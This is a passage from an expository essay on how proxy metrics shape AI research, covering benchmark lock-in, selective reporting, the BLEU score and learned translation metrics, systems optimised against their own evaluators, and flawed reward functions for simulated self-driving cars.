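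The publication counts alone cannot show that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that deep learning also benefited from graphics processors, large datasets and funding from a few technology companies. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a two-way process in which benchmarks reward the accuracy of large networks, and the opacity of those networks makes other kinds of assessment harder. A shared score can also help outsiders, as it did in 1987 and again in 2012, when many researchers preferred other methods but a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition competition by more than 10 percentage points.

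### Why a field may keep a metric it knows to be worse

The trap described earlier involved two laboratories. In a whole field, an author's best choice depends on how many others have already moved. Let s be the share of authors who use the old metric, and suppose that using it pays an author 3s, because its only value is that other people's results are comparable. A better metric pays

1 + 3(1 − s).

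The 1 is the benefit of measuring the right thing, and the rest comes from comparison with the others who have switched.

| Share using the old metric | Old metric pays | Better metric pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 4.0 |

An author gains by switching to the better metric only if s, the share of authors using the old one, is below two thirds. When everybody uses the old metric, each author gets 3, and one who switches alone drops to 1. If they all switched, each would get 4. A campaign that persuades only a fifth of the field fails, because the authors who switched get 1.6 and could get 2.4 by going back. If it persuades two fifths, the better metric gives 2.2 and the old one 1.8, so the remaining authors have a reason to follow and the campaign succeeds.

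During the move, people also get less than they had at the start. When a third of the field has switched, everybody gets 2.

DARPA was able to move a field past the threshold in one step because it chose the metric and paid the competitors. A large conference could perhaps do the same by changing what it asks of authors. Government agencies probably no longer can. Koch and Peterson quote Ken Church, a former research director at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying "NIST no longer matters," referring to the US standards institute that helped run the early evaluations.

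The game leaves out one way to escape lock-in, which is to report both scores. If a program can calculate the better score in a few minutes, an author can report it beside the old one and still compare results with earlier papers. Lock-in is therefore more likely when the better measure is expensive, as human ratings are, or when reviewers ask for the old one, as they have with BLEU, an automatic score for translations. Reporting both scores also does not guarantee that anyone will try to improve the new one.

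### The best of many attempts

Even a well-designed score can mislead if authors choose which results to publish. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, but its score varies between training runs because training starts from random values. If this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, a single run will show no gain on average. The best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent gain of nearly 0.8 points, and the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it, an apparent gain of 1.25 points.

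Suppose a rival group has a method that is truly better by half a point, and runs it once. If the first group reports the best of 10 runs, its useless method will score higher about two-thirds of the time.

This can happen even if every published score comes from a real run and no group runs its method twice. If 100 groups each try one useless idea and only the group with the highest score writes a paper, readers see the same gain of 1.25 points. A company that privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the best one gets a similar advantage.

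*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas over marginal gains on leaderboards, cites evidence that random variation between runs can be larger than the gains authors report, and that the choice of test set often decides which model looks best. An easy remedy is to rerun the winning version a few times and report the average of the new runs, which in the example would show no gain. But an author whose rivals report their best runs has little reason to do this alone.

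### Competition that selects people

When careers depend on a proxy, methods that raise it can also spread even if nobody adopts them for that purpose. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) simulates a population that competes on a proxy for a social goal, as scientists compete on publications. Each member's way of working serves the proxy and the goal to different degrees. In every round, newcomers who learn from the winners may replace members with low proxy scores.

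This model represents the quality of the proxy as the angle between the proxy and the goal, which are identical at 0°. The cosine of the angle measures how much the goal gains from work aimed purely at the proxy. The gain is 0.5 at 60°, zero at 90°, and −0.5 at 120°, where the work does harm.

The members also care about the goal itself, which limits the damage. Braganza finds that the population tends to settle at a level of corruption, meaning orientation towards the proxy, that depends on the proxy's quality and on how much people care about doing the job well. So the "inevitable" in the title does not mean total. He uses "lock-in" for corruption that persists when people widely acknowledge it but feel unable to act otherwise. The simulation shows that competition could produce this pattern, not that it has done so in any particular field.

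A second model applies the idea to scientists' routine choice of sample size. Braganza (2020), in *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, considers a scientist who earns money only from positive results and pays for every sample. Suppose that a publication brings in enough money for 200 pairs of samples, that a fifth of the hypotheses are true, and that true effects are of medium size. A careful study with 64 pairs detects a true effect 80% of the time. Allowing for 5% false positives, about 20% of such studies are publishable, so each earns enough for 40 pairs on average, a loss of 24 pairs. A careless study with 4 pairs is publishable only about 6% of the time, mostly because of false positives, but it earns enough for about 12 pairs on average, a profit of about 8.

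Extra training runs are the nearest equivalent in AI. They cost money and can make a publishable gain disappear. The incentive to skip them may be stronger than in Braganza's model, where publication requires a statistically significant result, because many AI papers report no statistical test.

Reviewers could remove the incentive by checking claims, if they had time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models what happens when they don't. In the model, reviewers can verify a fraction q of claims and judge the rest by proxies, such as a small gain on a benchmark. Researchers divide their effort between honest work that would survive a check and work that only looks good. They put less effort into honest work as q falls, and none if (1 − q)γ is at least as large as the return on the first unit of honest effort, where γ is the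 return on polishing the proxy.

The table applies their formulas to an example in which γ is 1.2, honest effort e returns ln(1 + e), and errors in the proxy vary as much across papers as true quality does.

| Claims per available check | Share verified (q) | Correlation of score with quality | Honest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 11% |
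| 6 | 17% | 0.77 | 0% |

Honest effort disappears while the scores still correlate fairly well with quality, so a venue's good reputation is poor evidence that its authors are still doing careful work. The correlations are probably a little too high, because the formula treats each score as a blend of a verified and an unverified judgement, whereas a real reviewer either checks a given claim or does not. Modelling reviewers that way lowers the correlation at two claims per check from 0.89 to 0.82. The effort column depends heavily on the assumed returns, which You and colleagues do not estimate from real conferences in their main argument.

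In this account, a small gain on a benchmark is a typical proxy. But You and colleagues also suggest that ImageNet made claims about image recognition easy to verify for a time, until the gains became small and people learned to game the test.

### What authors report

Several teams have read large numbers of AI papers to see what researchers value and measure. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences line by line for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. Performance was among the values most often used to justify the work. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Highly cited papers are a good sample of what the field rewards, but not of what it typically produces. The 15% figure is also less serious than it seems, because research on a general training algorithm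 may have little direct connection to society.

Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,867 results from an online repository of benchmark scores. They concluded that the large majority of the metrics in use could misrepresent a model's performance. For example, if 95% of patients in a dataset are healthy, a program that calls every patient healthy has an accuracy of 95%. Researchers had already proposed metrics that avoid such problems, but authors rarely used them. The switching game predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if most authors had never heard of the alternatives, and data on how often each metric is used cannot show which explanation is right.

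The most detailed evidence concerns language models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used keywords and help from a language model to narrow 46,114 conference papers to the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They had 29 experts examine these papers, and recorded what each benchmark's makers said it measured, how it did so, and what evidence they offered.

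| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on human ratings | 13.0% |
| Questions come at least partly from older benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Makers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Makers give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

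Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks came from datasets that happened to be available, as did some of the questions in another 27.0%.

Questions chosen for convenience can subtly distort what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

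The heavy use of exact matching fits the engineering reasons for simple proxies. The 53.4% figure is more direct evidence of what developers know, because it means the makers of about half the benchmarks had thought enough about validity to defend it in print. The others may have ignored the question, or may have seen no reason to discuss it if reviewers didn't ask.

Two experts read a random sample of 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the ones that model developers advertise most.

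### Why reusing a test set did less harm than expected

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Textbooks said to lock test sets in a vault, he explains, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Statisticians' standard objection to public benchmarks is that a test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy the first time, but if thousands of people keep whatever raises the score, they will gradually fit their methods to its particular questions.

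In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether existing models were as accurate on new images as on the original test images of two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. They collected the new images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10.

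That result is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears, because models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, part of that progress should have disappeared on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

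*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants can repeatedly test their entries against a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. A contestant who had fitted an entry to the public data would drop in the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

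The size of the test set explains part of this. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of about 0.18 points. If luck affects each model independently, the luckiest of 100 equally good models would gain about 0.45 points from the choice of images. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points and the luckiest model gains about 4.5. Selection can therefore easily decide the ranking on a small benchmark, even if it does little harm on a very large one.

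Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that they can rank models correctly even when the scores do not carry over to a new test. Suppose two models score 76% and 70% on an old test and 64% and 57% on a new one. The old scores overstate how well the models do on the new test, but the first model still ranks above the second. A researcher choosing which method to build on mostly needs the ranking, while a hospital deciding whether a diagnostic program is safe also needs an accurate score.

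The evidence from image recognition also applies less well to language models. The image models had not trained on the test photographs, but language models learn from huge amounts of text that may contain the test questions. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Models score significantly lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals or close copies were in their training data.

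### Whether the ranking is of the right thing

Both 2019 studies compared one test with another of the same kind, scored in the same way. Their results support the claim that the rankings were stable, but a stable ranking can still measure the wrong quality. For example, the hospital software that predicted patients' costs and its rivals would probably have ranked in the same order on a fresh sample of patients, but the winner would still have been the best predictor of cost, not of illness. Similarly, if a coding benchmark's faulty tests reject correct programs, they may do so just as reliably the next time.

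Psychologists face a similar problem in measuring qualities such as intelligence, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two of their checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A correlation of 0.9 across models between two mathematics benchmarks is encouraging, unless each correlates just as strongly with a reading test. In that case, all three may simply be tracking which models are larger. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

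These checks are worth having, partly because researchers can often run them on scores they already have. They work less well when the benchmarks share a flaw. If every mathematics benchmark scores only the final answer, a model that reaches right answers by bad reasoning will do well on all of them, and the agreement between benchmarks will look like evidence that the model can reason.

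## Machine translation and the BLEU score

Machine translation researchers want systems whose output people find accurate and natural. For about two decades, most of them measured this with BLEU, a score that counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with one written by a person. They also published criticism of BLEU for most of that time, so the case shows that researchers can keep using a measure even when they know its flaws.

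Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. Because human evaluations could take months, the researchers proposed using the score in place of human judges when developers needed quick or frequent results.

### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a system's translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. For each n from 1 to 4, a program calculates the precision pₙ, the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the system's output that also occur in the reference. Single words mostly test vocabulary, while longer runs also test word order. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the".

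Precision alone would favour a system that outputs only the few words it is sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has a larger number, r, then BP is e^(1 − r/c). The score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

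Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "The doctor told the patient not to take the medicine with alcohol."

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor told the patient to take the medicine with alcohol | 11/11 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 0.91 | 74 |
| The doctor warned the patient not to drink alcohol with the medicine | 10/12 | 5/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 1.00 | 30 |
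| The doctor told the patient | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.25 | 25 |

Dropping "not" reverses the doctor's advice but changes only a few n-grams, so that output scores 74. The paraphrase gives the right advice but scores 30, barely more than a fragment that ends before the advice begins.

This test is harsh because BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, preferably with several references. If a second reference matched the paraphrase, the paraphrase would score 100. Over thousands of sentences, the unfairness to paraphrases largely cancels out between competing systems, unless one paraphrases more often than the other.

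### What critics had published by 2020

In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn warned that BLEU could mislead researchers who compare systems of different types. Ehud Reiter reviewed the evidence in 2018 and concluded that it supported using BLEU to diagnose translation systems during development, but not to test scientific hypotheses. Most papers in the field claim that a new method translates better than an old one, which is a hypothesis of this kind.

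WMT, the field's annual conference and competition, has people judge the entries and then checks how well automatic metrics agree with their judgements. In 2019, the leading metrics' correlation with human judgement was as high as 0.9 across all the entries, but sometimes negative among the four best systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) discusses this worrying result and finds that outliers could produce such high correlations.

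For example, suppose people give four good systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 points, and their BLEU scores are 33, 32, 31 and 30. BLEU ranks them in the reverse of the order people do. If a terrible system with 40 points from people and a BLEU score of 10 is added, the correlation over all five is 0.98. That high correlation is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether a strong system has become slightly stronger.

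### What 769 papers reported

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino searched the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title. They kept the 769 that compared at least two systems and recorded by hand how each paper measured quality.

BLEU scores appeared in 98.8% of the machine translation papers surveyed. In 74.3%, BLEU was the only evidence of translation quality, with no other metric or human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the decade surveyed, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and showed that they agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, and only two appeared in more than two papers.

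One of those two was chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015. It compares runs of characters instead of words, so "medicines" earns partial credit where the reference has "medicine". Marie and colleagues calculated both scores for entries to the 2020 WMT competition. In Japanese-to-English translation, the NiuTrans system had the highest BLEU score, 26.6, ahead of Tohoku-AIP-NTT with 25.5, but Tohoku-AIP-NTT led on chrF by 0.536 to 0.535. In Chinese-to-English translation, WeChat AI scored higher on BLEU and Volctrans scored higher on chrF. In both cases, the human judges preferred the system with the higher chrF score.

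These two examples were chosen to make a point, and a lead of 0.001 is not statistically significant. The Japanese case is still evidence against BLEU, because its 1.1-point gap was statistically significant. An author who relied on BLEU and properly tested the gap would have confidently reported the wrong winner.

Most authors did not test for statistical significance. The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Meanwhile, nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, which few authors had done before 2015. Copying is risky because BLEU depends on how a program prepares the text. The researchers raised the BLEU score of the Tohoku-AIP-NTT translations from 25.5 to 27.8 without improving any of the wording, by splitting the translations and their references into words differently and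 standardising the punctuation. That gain is twice the gap between the two leading systems.

The SacreBLEU software, released in 2018, standardises how text is prepared for BLEU scoring, but many authors who copied scores did not use it. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied only on BLEU, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, skipped significance tests, and compared systems that had used different data.

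### Why authors kept using BLEU

The counts show what authors reported but not why. Marie and colleagues offer guesses about the reasons. Authors may have wanted scores comparable with earlier work, or found a difference in BLEU easier to interpret than a difference in an unfamiliar metric. Reviewers may also have asked for BLEU. As evidence they cite a review from a 2017 conference, whose writer was "suspicious of the fact that the authors present only METEOR results and no BLEU". (METEOR is an older rival metric.)

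That review shows that at least one reviewer applied such pressure, but not how many did. The suspicion was also fairly reasonable, because authors who can choose among a hundred metrics after seeing their results can probably find one on which their system scores best. Using the customary metric prevents this.

The wish for comparability fits the metric-switching game, in which nobody gains by being the only one to abandon a shared score. Copying scores would make switching harder, because an author who lacks a rival's translations cannot calculate chrF for them. But this difficulty explains only part of the reliance on BLEU. If 82.1% of papers in 2019 and 2020 relied on BLEU alone and about 40% copied scores, then at least 42% relied on BLEU alone and copied nothing. Their authors presumably had the output of every system they compared and could have added chrF in minutes. The most likely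 reason they didn't is that nobody required it.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the field as a whole. Marie and colleagues write that the community was well aware of all these problems, since earlier papers had described each of them. Individual authors may still have known little of that literature, and we can't tell what each author had read from a count of the metrics used.

They also don't think that authors should have abandoned BLEU. They call it a valid metric when used properly, and their guideline lets authors report it alongside a better metric or a human evaluation. BLEU also had a fairly good record of telling bad systems from decent ones.

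### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Learned metrics address BLEU's trouble with paraphrase. COMET, which the translation company Unbabel helped develop, and Google's MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Much like a reward model, each network takes a translation, usually with the original text or a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Because it compares more than surface wording, it can in principle score the correct paraphrase above the sentence without "not".

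The title of the results from WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics includes the advice "Stop using BLEU". *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) still described SacreBLEU as the most popular metric, but it did so in passing and gave no count like the one that ends in 2020.

The competition's own practice changed more clearly. The organisers' *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) left out BLEU and chrF because such metrics had for years agreed poorly with human judgement. A year later, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) averaged five scores for most languages. Three came from learned metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi), and two came from large language models that graded translations using a standard prompt called GEMBA. The organisers returned to a version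 of chrF only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which nobody had shown the newer metrics to be reliable.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that WMT's standard test of translation metrics favors adequacy (whether a translation keeps the original's content) over fluency (whether it reads well). A metric with the same bias therefore ranks higher than a more balanced one, and researchers who develop learned metrics to do well on the test will tend to reproduce the bias.

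### When systems train on the metric that judges them

A developer can use a learned metric as a reward during training, or have a system write many candidate translations and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a system writes 100 candidates for each sentence, and the metric's score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen candidate will score about 3.5 points above the average candidate, but only half of that gain, about 1.8 points, will be a real improvement in quality. A different metric with unrelated errors would show a gain of 1.8 points, but one with the same errors would again show 3.5.

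Tuning to a metric caused problems before neural networks became the standard approach. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (2015) describes a system tuned to a metric called BEER, which rewarded covering the reference's content more than it penalised extra words. The system's translations were 15% longer than the references. The fault was easy to see, and correcting the metric removed it. In preliminary results for Czech to English, people preferred the system tuned to the corrected BEER to all the other submissions, but not to the organisers' baseline, which used BLEU. Another system tuned to BLEU came last, so the results did not depend on the metric alone.

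The WMT organisers warned in 2024 that some entrants might have used COMET or MetricX to build their systems, which would give those systems artificially high scores. In 2025 they hoped that using language models as graders would reduce this bias, but some entrants had already used the GEMBA prompt as a reward. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged that averaging several metrics only partly solved the problem, because the learned metrics' scores correlate strongly with one another.

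Later that year, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human evaluation, which covered 16 language pairs. The automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system with 7 billion parameters, first in 15 of them. In 13 of those 15, people gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher average score than Shy-hunyuan-MT. The table gives the human scores, out of 100, for six languages in which the automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

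| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it with two rewards: a larger version of the xCOMET metric that judged it, and the GEMBA prompt with a different language model. Kocmi and colleagues write that this may explain the discrepancy. They observed similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

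This is only a possibility, because nobody compared the system with a version trained without those rewards. The Arabic result probably has another cause too. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics that don't check the output's language are likely to miss this.

Shy-hunyuan-MT still translated well after this training. People ranked it best, or joint best, among the small, openly released systems in 10 language pairs, and it scored higher than Gemini in Chinese and Korean. This looks like the example with 100 candidates, where optimising the metric brings a real gain and an exaggerated score. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, 2025) also trained a translation system with a learned metric in place of human preferences, and their human evaluation confirmed that it had improved.

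### Whether the field left the proxy or replaced it

The 2025 competition also included 15 language pairs without any human evaluation, in which the automatic score alone ranked the systems. In the 16 pairs that people judged, the organisers could not afford human evaluation of every system, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per pair. Human judges ranked these leading systems, and the automatic ranking became the official result for the remaining systems. A team could therefore gain from tuning its system to the metrics even in the pairs that people judged.

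Annotators spent about 180 hours evaluating English to Estonian translations alone, making 7,220 judgements at an average of 90 seconds each.

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system that year except obviously broken ones. It would select translations for them to judge as the evaluation progressed, and would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. The announcement did not give metric tuning as a reason for the changes, but the new rules remove most of the reward for it.

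Developers have moved to a newer proxy, scores given by language models. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, uses these scores rather than BLEU for its general translation results. For its main score, TransRubric, two language models list a translation's errors and grade it from 0 to 100. The team wants such a score to guide development as well as measure progress, so it may end up both shaping the systems and ranking them.

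There is a reasonable case for judges of this kind. In the team's own test, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations, and their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points. The team also inferred from the scores which of two translations each annotator preferred. The annotators' preferences matched a standard set by experts 54.7% of the time on average, while TransRubric's matched it 59.9% of the time. A developer who can afford only one annotator per translation might well do better with TransRubric.

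The report also reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics, in which the best language-model judges scored about 0.83 for agreement with people. The older chrF scored 0.746, slightly above a 2022 version of COMET (0.736) and clearly above the largest xCOMET (0.681). A variant of BLEU scored 0.725. Goodhart's law would predict that learned metrics lose their lead over older ones if many entrants had optimised for them. But WMT explains that any references in that year's test would be machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. This may have changed how well each metric did.

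Language-model judges may be biased towards some translation systems. TransRubric uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as one of its two judges and also tests it as a translator. With its reasoning mode on, the model came first on TransRubric's overall average, with 94.1 points against 92.1 for the runner-up. The same translations came fourth when scored using GEMBA and a judge from a different company. The two methods differ in more than the choice of judge, so this doesn't prove bias. Developers could check by having people compare the disputed translations, but at 180 hours per language pair, this is far too slow for daily development, so they will continue to rely on automatic judges for most decisions.

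## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Researchers who train simulated cars usually write their own reward functions, whereas translation researchers shared a single score. They want the car to reach its destination safely, legally and comfortably, and they have to express this as points that a program can award several times a second. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. Four of its five authors worked at Bosch, a German engineering company that supplies carmakers.

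The 19 papers included every one the researchers could find on the subject at leading robotics or machine-learning venues, plus a few from driving venues. They chose 10 for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for details. Only one of the 10 papers had fully described its reward function, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a drive and the discount factor.

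A reward function for driving is hard to write. Knox and colleagues list eight things a complete one would cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently. Much of a drive's value also depends on how it ends, perhaps an hour after the decisions that mattered, so developers may be tempted to use reward shaping.

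### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make, mostly without training anything.

| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | Does a drive that people agree is worse score higher? | 7 of 9 |
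| Risk tolerance | Does driving score above parking at a crash rate that people would reject? | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Does the trained car behave badly in a way that the reward encourages? | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
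| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means a reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. The result on missing attributes is highly subjective. For example, one paper's reward function penalised acceleration, which partly covers both fuel use and comfort, and Knox and colleagues had to decide whether that was enough.

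### Paying for a way of driving

Knox and colleagues sum up the usual advice on rewards as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Thirteen of the 19 papers went against this advice, with reward functions that encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, keep the steering wheel straight, overtake, or avoid changing lanes. These are reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

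A reward for a real outcome can also conflict with safety. For example, subtracting the cost of fuel from the reward slightly discourages the car from accelerating out of danger. The designer can fix this by weighting fuel and collisions according to how much people care about each. But distance from the lane centre has no correct weight, because people don't value it for its own sake.

The count of 13 depends on judgement, since few of the papers specified which rewards represented outcomes and which were only hints. Knox and colleagues left out two doubtful cases. One case rewarded cars for keeping to the right-hand lane, which some US states require by law.

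Eight of the 13 papers were studied closely. None of the eight separated its hints from its reward for outcomes, and none used a safe method such as the potential formula. Two acknowledged shaping the reward. Only Jaritz and colleagues, who trained cars in a racing game, discussed the harm. They wrote that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

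### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested how a reward function ranks drives by comparing two drives that almost anyone would put in the same order. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip earns 5 points and loses 3, so it scores +2. A parked car scores 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked. With a penalty of 20 points, the crash would score −15 and the ranking would be correct.

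Knox and colleagues estimated both scores for nine of the ten papers; in the tenth, a collision seemed to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and, on their reading, subtracted only 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a 1 km trip, the car that crashed halfway scored 501 and the parked car scored 0. The ranking would be the same even if Knox and colleagues had misread the damage term by a factor of a thousand.

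Another paper, on a system called CIRL, subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. Ten times a second, it also added points equal to the car's speed in km/h, so a car travelling at 60 km/h earned back the collision penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

These estimates assume that the car does nearly everything else right, and they ignore discounting. Discounting would make the crash look better in the 10 km example, because the penalty comes after the points and would shrink more than they do.

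A car trained on a reward that fails this test will not necessarily learn to crash. Even with the penalty of 3, a car that finishes the trip scores 10, and it would lose most of that by crashing halfway. If the car can learn to drive safely without making less progress, finishing the trip will still earn it the highest score.

The low crash penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. Suppose a cautious car never crashes but covers only 8 km per trip before time runs out, while a faster car finishes nine trips in ten and crashes halfway through the tenth. With a penalty of 3, the faster car averages 9.2 points, more than the cautious car's 8. With a penalty of 20, the faster car's average falls to 7.5, so the cautious car scores higher.

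### How many crashes a reward accepts

Even when a reward function scores a crash lower than staying parked, a car that crashes often can still score higher by driving. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked.

For the example reward, let the trip be L kilometres long and the crash penalty c points. If the car completes k trips for every trip that ends in a crash halfway, then for each crash it covers

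kL + L/2 kilometres

and scores

kL + L/2 − c points.

A car that drives c kilometres per crash, where c is the crash penalty in points, scores zero, the same as a parked car. With a penalty of 20, driving and parking score the same at one crash per 20 km, or three completed trips for every two crashes.

This holds only if c is greater than L/2, which is 5 points on a 10 km trip. Below that, driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash. The threshold rises with trip length, so a penalty of 20 passes the crash-or-park test at 10 km but fails it on any trip longer than 40 km.

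Only two of the nine published rewards scored the crash below the parked car. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. A crossing that takes 4 seconds scores 0.8, a crash scores −10.1, and a car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. Compared with waiting, a completed crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so about five crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than waiting unless the car crashes more than once every 110 metres.

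The other was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its break-even point was one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate that American drivers aged 16 or 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit crash about once every 2,000 km. Even the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, would favour driving over not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. In the 10 km example, a designer would need a penalty of about 2,000 points to match even the teenagers' crash rate.

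The result depends on how many points a car loses by staying parked. LeTS-Drive has no positive rewards, so even a successful drive loses about 31 points. Knox and colleagues deducted 120 points from the parked car for sitting through the two-minute time limit, although the developers did not treat reaching that limit as the end of the task. If the parked car scored 0 instead, it would outscore even a perfect drive, and the reward would favour staying parked at any crash rate. The same change to the intersection reward only moves its break-even point from 110 to about 260 metres. The finding that none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenagers' is therefore secure for all but LeTS-Drive, where it is debatable.

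### What the authors knew

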